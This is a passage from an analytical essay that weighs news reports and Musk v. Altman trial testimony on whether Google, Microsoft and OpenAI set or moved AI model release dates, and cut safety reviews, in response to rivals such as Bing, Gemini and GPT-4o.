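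The history of the project suggests that Google's plans had little to do with when Microsoft launched its chatbot. Microsoft employees were already writing down their concerns about a planned chatbot in about May 2022. That summer, Nadella decided that OpenAI's technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it, months before ChatGPT came out or Google declared its code red. Google's dominance of search was surely a reason to build the product, but there is no sign that a Google release, actual or expected, changed the launch date.

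In March 2023, a month after Bing's launch, the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote in an email seen by the Times that it was an "absolutely fatal error" to worry just then about problems the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, and that the lead is sometimes only a matter of weeks. The email is good evidence of how one senior person thought about speed, but not of how Microsoft chose 7 February for the launch.

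The Times reported that Microsoft began breaking up one of its largest technology ethics teams in the autumn of 2022. The few people left joined daily meetings with the Bing team as it raced to launch, and Microsoft laid them off in March. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, replied that experts from across the company had worked on Bing and that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. None of this shows that Microsoft dropped or cut short a particular test, though fewer reviewers may well mean a weaker review. Microsoft's use of GPT-4 in Bing in India later came up in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI.

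Nadella talked about the launch again in October 2023, when he testified under oath in the US Justice Department's lawsuit accusing Google of monopolising search. His testimony was mostly about the agreements that made Google the default search engine on phones and computers, and he played down the idea that AI would change the market, Fortune (2023) reported. When the judge asked about AI, he attributed his optimism in February to "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023). He had reason to promote Bing at the launch, but The Decoder also pointed out that he had a strategic reason to be modest in court, because praising Bing's prospects would have helped Google's defence.

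The same case produced a 2019 email, which the court released in 2024 after news organisations intervened. In the email, with the subject line "thoughts on OpenAI", Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Nadella and Bill Gates that he was "very, very worried" by how far Microsoft had fallen behind Google in training AI models (Confino, 2024). The email helps explain why Microsoft invested in OpenAI that year, but it was written much too early to explain a launch in 2023.

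The Justice Department also argued that ChatGPT and other innovations might have come out years earlier if Google had not monopolised search, according to OODA Loop (2024). This is a lawyer's claim about a whole market, and it isn't based on any company's release schedule. The Information reported that at a remedies hearing in April 2025, the department turned to Google's tactics in AI, again as a question of market power. Reporting on the case covers strategy and distribution, but not when Google planned to release Bard or Gemini, or why either date changed.

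### Gemini in December 2023

Google intended Gemini to catch up with GPT-4. According to a report in The Information, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Delays Release of Gemini AI That Aims To Compete With OpenAI*, Google representatives told some cloud customers that they would have access by November 2023, then told them to expect it in the first quarter of 2024. The report cited two people with direct knowledge. One factor in the delay was doubt about whether Gemini could equal or surpass GPT-4, according to UC Today's summary of the same report, *Google Delays Launch of GPT-4 Rival Gemini* (2023).

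At the start of December, The Information reported a further delay, citing two people with knowledge of the decision. Pichai had scrapped launch events planned for the following week in California, New York and Washington, and Google had postponed Gemini's public debut until January. One of the two people said the reason was that Gemini did not reliably handle some queries in languages other than English. On 4 December, the outlet reported that Google was planning a virtual preview, perhaps that week. Google presented Gemini on 6 December.

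Google's plans changed less than the headlines suggest, though it appeared to reverse itself twice in a few days. The Decoder's *Google delays its GPT-4 competitor "Gemini" until next year* (2023) appeared on Sunday 3 December and placed the cancelled events in the next week, so Google seems to have launched Gemini in the week it had originally chosen. It replaced live events in three cities with an online presentation, and it released less. The public got Gemini Pro, a mid-sized model. In a comment for The Information on launch day, Peers judged it comparable to what OpenAI had released a year before. Google held back the largest version, Gemini Ultra, which it hoped would match GPT-4, until February 2024.

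Google also put Gemini Pro into Bard in English only at first. If the model's weakness was in other languages, launching in English was an obvious way to avoid it.

The report of a delay was therefore correct about the most important model but wrong about the public debut. The Decoder had also understood that Bard would not get Gemini until the new year, but Bard got it that week. The sources may have described the plan accurately when they spoke, before Pichai changed it. The report itself may have prompted the change, since news that Google had postponed its most important launch of the year was embarrassing and a preview was a quick way to respond. No one has said so, and Google could hardly have prepared a presentation from nothing in two days. More likely, it reused material from the events it had cancelled.

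The Information suggested that the preview may also have been meant to ease pressure from investors who wanted proof that Google could catch up with OpenAI. If so, competition with OpenAI caused both the delay and the haste. Google lost credibility every month it had no answer to GPT-4, but it would have lost more by releasing a flagship that compared badly. A company with several sizes of a model can avoid this dilemma by releasing a small one first and holding back the big one. If Google meant to reassure investors, it did not succeed on the first day, when its shares fell.

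Judged by the four claims, Gemini's launch was nearly the opposite of Bard's. Google delayed the main model, partly because it wanted to meet the standard set by OpenAI's GPT-4. There is no evidence that Google shortened its tests. According to the one source, Pichai, the chief executive, cancelled the events because a test had found a fault. Google's presentation of Bard ten months earlier had contained a mistake, and Pichai may not have wanted to risk another at events in three cities.

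### Gemini in 2025: a late report and a launch without a story

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company considered the release experimental, had already tested the model and would publish a report when the model became generally available. Critics objected that the public was already using the model, and when Google published the report in April, they said it lacked detail.

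The late report does not show that Google tested the model late, and this episode offers no evidence that Google moved the release date or had a competitor in mind. The episode does resemble Bard's launch in how Google labelled the model. In 2023 Gennai said that reviewers had no say in whether to launch Bard because it was an "experiment". Two years later Google gave the model's "experimental" status as the reason outsiders could not yet read about the testing. Both times the label let Google release a model to the public before completing a step it would otherwise have expected of itself.

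The best-known inside story about Gemini 3, which Google released in November 2025, comes from a competitor, OpenAI. In a memo, Sam Altman declared a code red at OpenAI, and Fortune (2025) compared it to the one Google had declared three years earlier. The memo is evidence of how Gemini 3 affected OpenAI's plans, but it doesn't explain why Google released the model in November.

### The model that never came

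Google did not release a new "Pro" model, the tier it uses for its flagships, at Google I/O in May 2026, though outsiders had expected Gemini 3.5 Pro there. Pichai said on stage that it would come the next month, and a company blog post repeated the promise, according to Siegler's *Google (Again) Clearly Needs to Unite Their AI Clans*.

Most of the planned dates discussed so far come from anonymous sources, but the chief executive gave this one publicly, so the delay is beyond dispute. Google did not release the model in June. Reuters' *Google Gemini launch delayed as tech falls short of internal goals* (2026) summarises a mid-July Bloomberg report that the model was months behind schedule because Google was trying to improve it, above all at writing code. According to another summary, 凤凰网科技's *编程能力不达标，谷歌推迟发布旗舰大模型Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026), Google changed the training data in late June to improve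 the model's coding, but the results were disappointing. Both articles take their insider claims from Bloomberg, so they count as one source.

Ten current and former employees told Bloomberg that the delay had frustrated people at Google, many of whom worried about losing ground to Anthropic and OpenAI. This is evidence that competitors made the delay painful, but it doesn't establish that they caused it. The stated cause is that the model missed internal goals. Google probably based those goals on what its competitors' models could do, since few programmers would buy a flagship that is worse at coding than its rivals. If so, competitors did push the date back, as GPT-4 seems to have done with Gemini in 2023, but the accounts don't say how Google set its goals.

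The delay may have other causes. The employees blamed layers of internal approval, because Google has to fit each model into search, maps, YouTube and other products. Google was also discussing the model's capabilities and safety standards with the US government, which had asked OpenAI to delay a model in June. Google's spokesperson called the talks productive and said the company was still testing 3.5 Pro with partners. Neither the company nor Bloomberg's sources said officials had delayed the model.

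The employees' account also suggests that a company doesn't always hurry when its leaders feel threatened. According to two former employees, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and others wanted to move faster on AI coding, but competing factions slowed them down. The code red in 2022 had helped Google overcome this kind of obstruction. By 2026, one employee said, racing had become normal at the company. If that is right, outsiders would learn less from a new code red than they did from the first, and it might achieve less too.

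Gemini 3.5 Pro never came out, as mobiFlip's *Gemini 4 kommt bald* (2026) noted in September. Because a cancelled model has no release date, lists of releases and the statistical studies based on them omit the clearest case of a changed date in Google's recent history. The claims about shortened testing and harm don't apply here, because Google kept testing the model and never released it to the public.

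### Gemini 4

By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new flagship models, and some Gemini users doubted that Google's would ever appear, according to TechRadar's *'I also want to feel the frontier'*. At The Information's conference on 23 September, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said that Gemini 4 was close, according to the publication's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*. He said the model was still in a "refinement" phase and would not give an exact date, but said it would come out before the very end of 2026. mobiFlip guessed October or November.

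Google unveiled the model, Gemini 4 Argon, a week later. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported on 30 September that the company was giving it to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Paying subscribers to the Gemini app began to get it on 13 October, according to *Gemini app rolling out Gemini 4 Argon* (Li, 2026).

OpenAI had held its developer conference on 29 September, just after postponing GPT-6.1 Astra. Google's timing is weak evidence that it was seizing an opportunity. OpenAI had also launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both released models on the 22nd. Counting only those three dates, nine of the thirty days in September fell within a day of a rival's event, so a date picked at random had a three in ten chance of being that close to one.

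Kavukcuoglu's remarks are better evidence than the closeness of the dates. If the model needed only refinement on 23 September, OpenAI's conference probably shifted the announcement by days and hardly affected development. As with Bard, Google could also choose when to show the model to selected partners and open it to everyone else later. The public waited six weeks for Bard and the first subscribers waited 13 days for Gemini 4, but giving a model to security specialists first is a reasonable precaution whatever a competitor is doing. To show that Google timed the announcement to counter OpenAI, one would need to know what date the partners had been expecting.

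## Musk v. Altman: what sworn testimony showed about OpenAI's releases in 2022 and 2023

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced sworn testimony about three of the company's releases, whereas most of what outsiders know about Bard and Gemini comes from reporters and their unnamed sources. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and donated $38 million to it. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, accusing them of abandoning the charity's mission in order to make money. He wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their jobs and, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), sought $150 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Musk, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified in court. Jurors also watched recorded depositions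 of Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, and two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

OpenAI won on 18 May, when a nine-member advisory jury unanimously decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk had three years to sue, and the jurors found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). He called the ruling a calendar technicality and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Appeals courts don't normally hear witnesses, so any new testimony would have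 to come from a second trial.

The jury did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), so it made no finding on whether the witnesses told the truth about OpenAI's launches.

Musk's lawyers raised those launches to show that OpenAI's leaders had sidelined the nonprofit's board and its safety rules. They asked whether anyone had told the directors about a launch, and whether anyone had reviewed the model. Neither question is about why OpenAI launched when it did. Whether a company told its directors about a launch doesn't show whether it had planned the launch for a year or rushed it in response to a competitor.

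### ChatGPT and the board

Toner testified that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, according to the courtroom blog *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She had said this in public before and now repeated it under oath. It did not surprise her, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". She concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee the company.

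Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about such a big launch happening "without any semblance of board communication". She said it was the first concern about Altman that she raised internally. McCauley agreed in her deposition that Altman's failure to inform the board was one of the incidents that led it to dismiss him in November 2023. The exchange was published in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026).

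All three were in a position to know whether anyone had told them. Zilis's "entire board" can't be literally right, since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors and worked at the company. But the testimony is very strong evidence that OpenAI left at least some of its outside directors uninformed.

Zilis's remark probably does not mean that the board had warned against launching ChatGPT, although Khaleej Times placed it in the period when OpenAI was preparing the release. In the fuller quotation, she complained that nobody had told the directors, so they must have complained afterwards. Her testimony is not evidence that anyone on the board thought ChatGPT was unready.

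Zilis is the witness with the closest ties to Musk. She works for his company Neuralink, she is the mother of four of his children, and his lawyers represented her at the trial. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) includes a 2018 text exchange in which she asked Musk whether she should stay "close and friendly" to OpenAI "to keep info flowing", and he told her to do so. On cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy pointed out that Zilis now remembered messages she had been unable to recall in her deposition. Her ties to Musk and her changed recollection are good reasons to be careful with her account of how upset the board was. They matter less for the basic fact, because Toner and McCauley confirmed it and have no such ties.

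Altman rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest, but the main reports of his own testimony include no specific answer about ChatGPT. He could reasonably have pointed out that most staff expected few users and that the chatbot ran on an older model. In a November 2015 email, Altman had told Musk that OpenAI's rules would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Few people would have put a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 in that category.

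The board's ignorance of the launch is very weak evidence about whether the rumour prompted it. The two-week schedule may have left no time for a board meeting, but there was ample time to email the directors. If Altman usually told them little, as Toner said, they would probably have learned about ChatGPT from Twitter whether or not he was worried about Anthropic.

### GPT-4 in India

OpenAI's internal Deployment Safety Board, in which Microsoft took part, reviewed certain models before release. Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, including on safety, testified on 7 May that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents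 as the technology gets more powerful".

McCauley agreed with a lawyer's statement that Altman had failed to tell the directors that a GPT-4 test had launched in India without the joint review. As a director, she knew what Altman had told her, but she would have had to learn from someone else that the review had not taken place. Campbell's job put her closer to the review process, though nothing suggests that she took part in the decision to launch.

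OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to say that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. She also accepted that building very advanced AI probably required a lot of money. Neither answer contradicts her account of what happened in India, and TechCrunch reported no challenge to it. Robertson and colleagues noted that Microsoft's lawyers spent much of the trial asking witnesses to confirm that Microsoft had not been present at the events they described. That approach would not have helped with India, because Microsoft deployed the model there.

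This is the only one of the three releases for which sworn testimony supports something like the third claim, that a company shortened testing. A model reached users before a required review. But no witness is reported to have said that Microsoft skipped the review because of a rival or that the launch date had moved. Microsoft wanted to take search users from Google, but it could also have missed the review because it and OpenAI had not agreed on who needed to ask whom for permission. The lawyer who questioned McCauley called the release a "test", which suggests it was limited and may be why somebody thought no review was necessary.

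It is also unclear how much the review would have found. Toner testified that there was no clear-cut way to test models for safety, because making them was "more like alchemy than chemistry". She said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If the early reviews were that rough, skipping one may have made little difference. Campbell's point about precedent still holds, since staff who get used to skipping a poor review may later skip a good one. The evidence from the person who raised the problem points against the fourth claim, about harm.

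### GPT-4 Turbo and the legal department

Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, as she understood it, she answered "No". *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reported the exchange without naming the model. The New Yorker had identified it as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. OpenAI presented GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, at its developer conference in November 2023.

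Murati checked Altman's account with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its top lawyer. According to Peters, she testified that the two men's accounts did not match. To be safe, she then made sure the model went through the safety board.

Murati knew what Altman and Kwon had each told her, but not necessarily what Kwon had told Altman. Altman may have invented the legal advice, misunderstood a remark by Kwon, or heard it from another lawyer. Murati described the difference between the two men's accounts as "misalignment", which doesn't rule out a mistake. Kwon is the obvious person to ask, but a message from him to Altman would be better evidence than anyone's memory.

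McCauley also agreed that Altman had misrepresented the legal department's position on GPT-4 Turbo, but she added that "we saw screenshots to that effect", so her knowledge came from documents that somebody had shown the board. If those screenshots came from Murati, or from a conversation she took part in, McCauley's testimony does not independently corroborate Murati's account. It does show that the complaint existed in 2023, before Musk sued, so neither woman made it up for the trial.

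Musk's lawyer Steven Molo went further than Murati, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was required, according to the trial report in Piedmont Exedra. Molo put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofits at $1,500 an hour. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He had no firsthand knowledge of the release and was giving an opinion on facts that Molo had asked him to assume.

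If the model in Murati's testimony was GPT-4 Turbo, her account conflicts with Molo's. Hers is much more likely to be right, because she was there and had no reason to invent a review that made Altman's conduct look less serious. Someone who read only the questions to Schizer would think OpenAI had skipped the safety review for GPT-4 Turbo, but the testimony of Murati, Musk's own witness, indicates that it had not.

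The testimony suggests that Altman was willing to skip a review that his chief technology officer thought necessary. He may have wanted to save time before the developer conference, though nobody is reported to have testified to that, and the conference would have been an ordinary deadline that didn't involve a rival. The result might have been different without Murati's intervention, so evidence about one executive's wishes can't establish what a company did.

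McCauley mentioned one more incident of this kind when she agreed with a lawyer that the board's reasons for dismissing Altman included his statement that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. The lawyer described the incident in one sentence, without identifying the enhancements or saying which of them lacked approval. Her answer is evidence that the directors believed Altman had misinformed them, but it reveals little about any particular release.

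Altman responded to all of this in general terms. On 12 May he testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). When Molo asked whether he had misled people in business, Altman said he did not think so, according to DW.

### What the witnesses stood to gain

Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, competes directly with OpenAI. OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Before the trial, Musk asked the judge to exclude all evidence about xAI's business, its bid for OpenAI's assets and its chatbot, Grok. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) granted only part of the request.

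Musk's stake in the case probably affected which launches the jury heard about more than what the witnesses said. His lawyers had no reason to bring up a model that OpenAI had reviewed on time and told every director about. The testimony therefore shows that former insiders could point to a few skipped reviews, but it can't show how often OpenAI skipped them.

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had a different interest. They had voted to dismiss Altman, but he returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley then lost their seats. All three would naturally want others to think they had made the right decision.

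Sutskever put his complaints in writing in 2023, before Musk sued in February 2024, so he was not trying to help Musk's case. His 52-page memo to the board accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He confirmed in court that he had written it, and said he had been thinking about these concerns for about a year before Altman's dismissal. McCauley recalled receiving dozens of pages of examples from him. But Sutskever was trying to persuade the directors to act, and would have chosen his examples accordingly.

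Sutskever later signed a letter supporting Altman's return because, he said in his deposition, he thought "OpenAI would be destroyed" otherwise. Heath found a text exchange indicating that Sutskever had about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares at the time, so he stood to lose a fortune if the company collapsed. His change of mind is therefore weak evidence that the memo was wrong. The reported passages of the memo concern Altman's honesty and his treatment of colleagues, and don't mention a release date.

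Murati and Campbell are harder to dismiss as Altman's enemies. Murati now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, but in 2023 she wanted Altman to stay and pressed the board to justify its decision more fully. She testified that her criticism of him was "completely management related". Campbell signed the letter asking for his return, although she told the jury she did so because she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise go to Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. Both also gave evidence that helped OpenAI, which a witness determined to damage the company would probably have left out. Campbell said the model in India was not very risky, and Murati said the review she had insisted on took place.

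The public mostly learned about the testimony through reporters, who sometimes got it wrong. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports that McCauley described a false statement about the need to review GPT-4 Turbo before its launch in India. In the deposition Heath published, the lawyer asked about India and GPT-4 Turbo separately, and the India question was about a test of GPT-4. Bloomberg wrote that Murati recalled Musk "creating chaos" among executives, while Khaleej Times reported that she used those words about Altman. The Khaleej Times version fits the rest of her testimony much better.

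### Looking for a reason behind the dates

The main published accounts of the trial contain no testimony or exhibit that explains why OpenAI launched ChatGPT, GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo when it did.

The Verge's list covers the exhibits made public by 1 May, nearly all of them about OpenAI's founding, funding and control. The exhibits mention competitors repeatedly, but as a reason to raise more money. In January 2018, for example, Musk warned that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". On 11 May, after two weeks of testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no "smoking-gun document" had appeared, though this referred to Musk's claims about the charity.

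The four executives who might have explained the timing of a release talked about other things. Altman's reported testimony covers Musk's demands for control, OpenAI's need for money and Altman's dismissal. The published parts of Brockman's deposition cover his wish to become a billionaire and how important that was to him compared with OpenAI's mission. Sutskever discussed his memo and Musk's push for a controlling stake. Nadella said in his deposition that he was always dissatisfied with Microsoft's rate of progress, both in itself and "vis-à-vis competition". This helps explain Microsoft's interest in OpenAI, but it has no bearing on any launch date.

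Heath also found an exhibit relevant to when ChatGPT might otherwise have come out, a chapter from a book that Nadella was co-writing in 2023. The chapter describes a dinner at Bill Gates's house on 24 August 2022, where Altman demonstrated "a forthcoming release of ChatGPT powered by GPT-4". This agrees with reports that OpenAI had considered launching its assistant together with GPT-4. But Nadella and his co-author wrote the chapter after ChatGPT had become famous, and they may have described an earlier plan in terms of the later product.

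Musk's lawyers suggested a commercial motive. According to one of their filings, Microsoft told Altman that OpenAI needed to generate $100 million in revenue to secure its next $10 billion investment. The filing adds that the companies began negotiating in the summer of 2022 and that OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. This is one side's argument, and it does not explain ChatGPT well, because the chatbot was free at launch and earned nothing until OpenAI added a paid version. Nadella did not urge Altman to release that version until ChatGPT had become a hit. Even if the lawyers are right, the pressure came from an investor rather than from a rival's release.

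The clearest evidence that rivals influenced release timing concerns a different product. In an email from the case, quoted by Willison (2026), Altman told the board on 1 October 2022 that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it "soon, before Stability or someone else does", referring to Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. He added that such a release would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to raise money.

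In text messages from the same year, Sutskever complained to Murati and others that OpenAI was not going far enough "to really hurt stability". Murati favoured sharing more of OpenAI's technology but objected to rushing something out "in a couple of weeks at any cost" because they had heard Stability was about to open up a similar model. She wrote that this was "not in line at all with my motivations". She may have meant the model in Altman's email or another one.

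Like Google's internal memos about ChatGPT, these messages are better evidence of motive than anonymous recollections, and Altman stated his reason to his own board. But he was describing a plan, and OpenAI released no such language model that year. The email gives no earlier date, so it can't show that OpenAI moved a release date. It does show that Altman told the directors about an unreleased model two months before some of them learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, so he evidently could keep them informed when he chose to.

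The messages make the story about ChatGPT's launch somewhat more believable, because they show that by November 2022 OpenAI's leaders had already talked about hurrying a release over something they had heard about a competitor. A rumour about Anthropic could easily have had the same effect.

They also raise the possibility that people who recalled the autumn of 2022 years later mixed up the two episodes, or attached Anthropic's name to a more general fear. In both stories, OpenAI hears that a rival is about to release something and considers releasing its own product in about two weeks. The New York Times's column named no rival, so Stability may have been one of those that worried OpenAI's executives. Hao and Reuters both identified Anthropic, so a mix-up is plausible but not the most likely explanation.

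Coverage of the case has not reported any message about the Anthropic rumour, even though the court unsealed thousands of pages. This is weak evidence that no such message exists. Suppose there was a 50% chance before the trial that one existed, and a 30% chance that, if it did, lawyers would file it and a reporter would notice it. Its absence from the coverage then lowers the probability that it exists to 41%. The drop is small because Musk's case was about a charity and its money, so his lawyers had little need to prove why ChatGPT came out on 30 November.

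## GPT-4o and Google I/O: what reporters established

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google I/O opened. Mira Murati hosted the launch and would have known why OpenAI chose that date, but the published testimony from Musk's case doesn't cover GPT-4o. Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from anonymous sources in three news reports published between July and October 2024. OpenAI also published a *system card* that August, which reports on the model's safety tests.

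Before any insider spoke to the press, people suspected that OpenAI had timed its launch to upstage Google. Two days after the launch, Sharon Goldman wrote in Fortune that social media had been full of guesses about how OpenAI might "steal Google's thunder", perhaps with a search engine or GPT-5. She called the event a "preemptive product launch". Google also tried to upstage OpenAI, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tried To Steal OpenAI's Thunder 45 Minutes Prior To OpenAI's GPT-4o Announcement* (2024). About 45 minutes before OpenAI's presentation, it posted a video of its Gemini model answering questions about a live camera feed. Anyone can time a video post to the minute, so this reveals little about how Google schedules its model releases. The early speculation does affect how much weight the later reports deserve, because OpenAI's employees knew the same dates as everyone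 else and may have inferred the motive from them.

### One week of tests

The Washington Post published the first inside account in July 2024 (reprinted in the Sun Journal). It concerns the Preparedness Framework, a policy OpenAI adopted in 2023 for testing models for catastrophic risks before release. GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply it. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date, and that some members of the safety team felt pressured to speed through the tests to meet it. The testers completed the evaluations in one week, despite complaints from employees.

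OpenAI invited employees to a launch party at one of its San Francisco offices before the testing began. One of the three complained that the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

The Post's most useful source, a representative of the preparedness team who was also anonymous, defended the tests. He said that a week had been enough to complete them but acknowledged that the timing was "squeezed". He had anticipated the problem and spoken in April to company leaders, including Murati. They agreed that if the evaluations found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

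A few weeks before the launch, the team began dry runs so that it could start testing as soon as it received the model. It booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the test results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that there would be little time to analyse them.

The fallback plan makes the party look less reckless, because OpenAI expected to launch some version of GPT-4o whatever the tests found and could send out invitations before it knew which one. But the plan could only work if a test revealed the problem before launch day.

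OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She also said it had committed to allowing more time in future. The representative recalled the team saying, "Let's not do it again." These concessions deserve more weight than the denial, because a company happy with its schedule would have no reason to promise a longer one.

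The Post also quoted two former employees by name, but neither adds much about this launch. William Saunders, who complained of "rushed and not very solid" safety work, had resigned in February, before these tests. Jan Leike resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He had led a different team, and the words the Post quoted don't mention a launch date.

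Nobody in the Post's article gives a reason for choosing May or mentions Google I/O.

### Where the Google motive comes from

At the end of September, Seetharaman (2024) reported in The Wall Street Journal article *The Reason So Many Senior Executives Are Leaving OpenAI* that current and former employees accused the company of rushing product announcements and safety testing. According to a summary of the reporting, *OpenAI Facing Internal Conflicts Amid Sam Altman’s Push for Moneymaking Products*, researchers had nine days to evaluate GPT-4o and worked 20 hours a day, with no time to double-check the results, because OpenAI's leadership wanted to upstage Google by launching before Google's conference.

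A few days later, Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI*, gave a similar account from their own interviews and explained the motive in more detail. Their sources said OpenAI knew Google planned to tease a model with similar capabilities at I/O. OpenAI wanted to draw attention away from it and keep people from concluding that Google was pulling ahead. Safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, but she said this date could not change.

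OpenAI denied this, saying that only its internal safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. That is hard to reconcile with what the preparedness representative had told the Post. If readiness alone had set the date, OpenAI could have waited for the test results, and its leaders would not have needed a fallback plan in April to launch an older version on time. The plan is good evidence that they had decided to launch on that date whether or not the final model passed its tests.

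The plan doesn't show that OpenAI set the date because of Google. But OpenAI presented GPT-4o in a live webcast, not at a conference, so it could probably have moved the date by a week without much difficulty. Its refusal suggests that it had a reason to want that Monday. Google I/O is the obvious candidate, although a promise to a business partner or a wish to avoid embarrassment could also explain it.

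Two newsrooms reported the Google motive, but they may not have had independent sources. Kahn and colleagues at Fortune attribute it to "sources", so they had at least two. They add that several sources independently confirmed "aspects" of the Journal's timeline, but don't specify whether the motive was one of them. Both articles appeared within a week of Murati's resignation, when reporters were probably calling many of the same people. Both also mention nine days of testing and 20-hour days. Two people would be unlikely to recall both figures identically, so there is a good chance that someone spoke to both outlets, or had read the Journal's article before talking to Fortune.

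The safest count is one independent account of the Google motive, with a fair chance of a second. No named insider has confirmed the motive, and neither article quotes a document that does. The Post's sources don't add to this count because the Post does not report that they gave any motive.

How the sources knew the motive matters more than how many there were. A safety tester would know how many days the team had, but might know only secondhand why the leadership would not move the launch. The sources' account is strong evidence if Murati told the teams that the date could not change because of Google. But if they inferred the motive from the calendar, as people on social media had already done, their account adds no evidence beyond the dates themselves.

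A rough calculation shows how much depends on where the insiders got their explanation. An observer might start with odds of 1 to 3, or 25%, that OpenAI chose its date because of a rival. If a company has 12 launches a year, the chance that one would coincide with the rival's event by luck is about 13%. Because people had named I/O beforehand, the likelihood ratio is up to 1/0.13, or nearly 8, which raises the probability to about 72%. If the insiders heard the reason from someone who took part in the decision, their reports might multiply the odds by another 4, raising the probability to 91%. If they only inferred the reason from the dates, it stays at 72%.

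### Whether the date moved

The claim that OpenAI moved its release date has less support than the claim about its motive. Neither the Post nor Fortune reported that the launch was originally planned for a different date. Both describe a date that leaders set and then refused to change.

Weak evidence suggests that the launch had already been delayed. Altman appeared on the All-In podcast three days before it. According to an automated summary by TubeGraph, he had meant to discuss upcoming announcements on the show, but they were delayed. The summary is a poor source, and the announcements may not have included GPT-4o. If the summary is right, OpenAI was running late, and Google's conference may have served as a deadline that prevented further delay.

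If the sources are right about Google, GPT-4o was a reactive release even if its date never moved, because OpenAI chose the day with a rival in mind. In that case, OpenAI would probably have released it later than 13 May if not for I/O. Murati had granted delays before and might have granted this one. The preparedness representative thought a week was enough to complete the tests, so the delay would more likely have been days or weeks than months.

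OpenAI could also rush a release when no rival had an event coming up. According to one of Kahn and colleagues' sources, Altman pushed to release o1, a model built for harder reasoning problems, almost as soon as OpenAI had trained it. The source said Altman mainly wanted to show investors in a funding round that the company was still ahead. Many of Murati's teams thought o1 was not ready, and staff were still refining it after its launch in September 2024. Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, who sat on the OpenAI board's safety committee, replied that the release showed OpenAI's evaluations were rigorous.

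The comparison with o1 makes the GPT-4o account a little more believable, since the reporters' sources didn't blame Google for every rushed launch. It also weakens the argument that the safety teams would have had plenty of time if Google had held its conference in June, because Altman might have found another reason to hurry.

### Which tests OpenAI squeezed

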